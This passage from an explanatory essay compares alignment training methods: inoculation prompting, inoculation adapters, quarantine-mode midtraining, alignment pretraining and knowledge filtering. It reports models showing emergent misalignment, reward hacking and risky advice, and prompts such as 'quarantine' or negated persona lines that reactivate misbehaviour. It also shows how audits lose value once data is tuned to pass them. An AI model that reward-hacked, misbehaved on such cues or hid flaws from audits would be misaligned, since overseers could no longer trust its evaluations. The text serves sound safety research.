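The same arithmetic suggests two ways for the method to fail. If the model can't produce the trait on request, the starting weights are (0, 0) and training ends at (½, ½), so half of the trait remains. Even after successful inoculation, a prompt that partly resembles the instruction can set the second input to ½, and the second weight then brings the trait back to a strength of 0.55.

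Riché, Tan and colleagues found both failures in language models (*Inoculation Adapters*, 2026). Inoculation prompting did not prevent a model from learning a cipher it had never seen, or from learning hate speech, which its safety training made it refuse to produce on request. Inoculated models also misbehaved after prompts that negated the instruction ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant") or copied only its form ("You are a surprising, mysterious assistant").

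The wording takes some trial and error. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction that was similar but didn't describe the flaw gave no protection, and that mentioning malice worked better than mentioning only evil. In reinforcement learning, an instruction to misbehave can also lead the model to explore more bad strategies. Even so, the method reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others, cited by Riché and colleagues.

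### A removable source of bad behaviour

Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter. They first train this inoculation adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the real data, which contain both wanted and unwanted traits. They discard the first adapter before using the model.

In the two-weight picture, if the frozen adapter supplies 0.95 of the trait, the first weight learns the missing 0.05. Once the adapter is removed, a cue has nothing to reactivate. The adapter also doesn't depend on the model's willingness or ability to follow an instruction. In one test, the training answers were in French encoded with the unfamiliar cipher. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to answer in ordinary French, which was absent from that training, without reliably learning the cipher.

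There are three versions. The basic one keeps the first adapter at full strength, the gated one learns when to weaken it, and the version with complementary gates also adjusts the second adapter. Riché and colleagues compared them with other methods, including preventative steering, which pushes the model's internal activations towards the unwanted trait during training and stops afterwards. On average over nine set-ups, with the search for unexpected triggers covering three of them, the results were:

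| Version | Suppression of the unwanted trait | Retention of the wanted trait | Unexpected triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Strongest | Lower than with inoculation prompting | None found |
| Gated | Stronger than steering | Similar to steering | Weak ones in one set-up |
| Complementary gates | Similar to steering | Similar to ordinary fine-tuning | Clear ones in two set-ups |

An automated search for harmful prompts also found no new triggers for the basic and gated versions, though the researchers call this weak evidence. The averages are very uncertain, so the advantage over the best older methods may be small. A penalty on drift from the original model kept bad medical advice narrow, but a similar penalty did worst overall here, where the wanted trait had to spread beyond the training topic.

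The adapter requires an extra training run and examples of the unwanted trait, although the examples can come from an unrelated dataset. The curator also has to secure a set of weights whose only purpose is to make a model behave badly.

### An invented quarantine mode

An instruction in ordinary words can overlap with what users later write. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by inventing a token for a "quarantine" mode. A new token means nothing to the model at first, so they added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, they trained the model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly in quarantine mode, for research purposes, and well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with an instruction that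 put it in quarantine mode.

In a 120-billion-parameter model, this reduced the rate of risky advice outside the mode from 49% to 21%, and broader misalignment from 41% to 17%. The comparison model had the same instruction during fine-tuning but wasn't trained on the documents. Harmless features of the training data, such as answering in German, still carried over. Inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more and broader misalignment about as much, without the extra training stage.

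The new token did not keep the behaviour contained either. The researchers told the finished model that it was in one of several modes, using ordinary words and never the token itself:

| Mode named in the prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

With the word "quarantine", most of the benefit disappeared. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the same prompts had produced almost no misalignment.

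The method is also hard to tune. Ten million tokens of documents had little effect, 300 million had the most, and 1.8 billion had less than 300 million. One possible reason for the decline is that models learn negations and conditions poorly from documents, so with enough documents, the descriptions of bad behaviour outweigh the statement that it belongs only in quarantine. The settings that worked at 120 billion parameters were ineffective at 30 billion and had mixed results at 550 billion.

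Results were somewhat better with reinforcement learning. When only dangerous advice was rewarded, the broadest set of documents kept misalignment low outside quarantine mode with every random seed, while inoculation prompting failed with at least one seed. Inoculation prompting did better when the reward also covered following formatting instructions.

### A better starting point

A developer can also pretrain a model on documents that depict AI systems behaving well. In the two-weight model, this resembles starting from (½, −½) instead of (0, 0), so that the same training example leads to the ideal model. In 2025, Tice and others pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI increased misalignment, while extra documents about aligned AI reduced it from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate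 them. Anthropic's experiments with stories about admirable AI characters also suggest that such text improves a model's behavior.

One objection to the 2025 study is that it used multiple-choice questions about AI behaviour, and a model that has read many descriptions of good AI may know the right answers without acting on them.

It is also unclear how much the documents' content matters. O'Brien and colleagues wrote control documents in which quarantine mode either left the AI's good behaviour unchanged or made the AI relate every question to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, these documents still reduced risky advice by about 9 percentage points and broader misalignment by about 13. The documents about unsafe behaviour did better at 120 billion parameters, so content does matter. But because irrelevant documents can also have an effect, a study of alignment pretraining needs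 them as a control. In reinforcement learning, the control documents often failed to stop misalignment from spreading outside the mode.

A more basic limit is that a good starting point decides the outcome only when the competing solutions fit the data about equally well. It could not have confined the bad behaviour to medical advice, because the general solution fit the data better. If later training rewards bad behaviour strongly enough, it can move the model away from any starting point. Pretraining is also the most expensive stage to repeat, so a developer who finds a mistake in these documents may be unable to correct it until the next model.

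### Keeping knowledge out

Filtering dangerous knowledge from pretraining data is meant to limit what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Removing examples never shrinks S(x), so a model that knows the forbidden facts would still fit the remaining data perfectly. The filter works through φ, because training is very unlikely to produce a model that knows a detailed laboratory procedure if nothing in the data describes it. A preference for owls takes much less information to specify, and a model can learn it from number lists that pass a filter.

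In an earlier paper, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Inoculation does not offer this kind of protection. Tan and colleagues warn that an inoculated model may still learn unwanted knowledge.

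The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate researchers need. Work by Rathi and Radford in 2026 suggests that finer filtering can reduce this loss. In a test on medical knowledge, they found that removing individual tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects than removing whole documents.

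### Audits outside the optimization

Each of these defences can fail in a way that P doesn't measure, so the curator also needs evidence that wasn't used to choose the data. For example, when Anthropic trained on scenarios similar to its blackmail tests, its separate audits showed little improvement beyond the test results.

Suppose that 50 of 100 models are safe and 50 are unsafe, and that an audit passes every safe model but catches 45 of the unsafe ones. If the developer discards those 45, 5 of the remaining 55 models are unsafe, or about 9%. Suppose the curator instead revises the training data for those 45 models until they pass. If this fixes 30 of them and only hides the problem in the other 15, all 100 models pass and 20 are unsafe. The pass rate has risen from 55% to 100%, but a pass is now weaker evidence of safety because 20% of passing models are unsafe, up from 9%.

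A curator who tunes data to improve both the original proxy P and an audit score A is minimizing something like P + λA, where λ is the weight on the audit, so the audit has become part of the proxy. The audit was trustworthy because A agreed with F on models that nobody had chosen for their audit scores. The search now favours datasets on which A misses something, just as it favours those on which P does.

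Choosing among finished models has a milder version of this effect. If ten models all fail 30% of the time and an auditor tests each on 100 questions, the best-looking one will appear to fail about 23% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues' results may contain some of this optimism. They tuned their method at 120 billion parameters, where the main model's rates were 21% and 17%. Training again with the same amount of newly sampled documents gave 26% and 19%. Chance could explain differences of this size, but they are in the direction that selection would produce.

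A developer can slow this down by having a separate team run the audit and tell the curator only whether a model passed. If the curator stops at the first pass, every earlier result was a failure, so the curator could have written down the whole sequence of revisions in advance. Auditing ten attempts then carries no more statistical risk than auditing ten models fixed beforehand. The Aligned-PAC certificate that needed 120 fresh requirements for one model would need a little over 210 for ten attempts.

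The drawback is that the curator doesn't learn what to repair. Once the audit team explains a failure and the curator changes the data in response, the questions that revealed the failure belong to P, and the next audit needs new ones. Some of these should be of a different kind, because new questions of the same kind would miss the same kinds of failure as the old ones.
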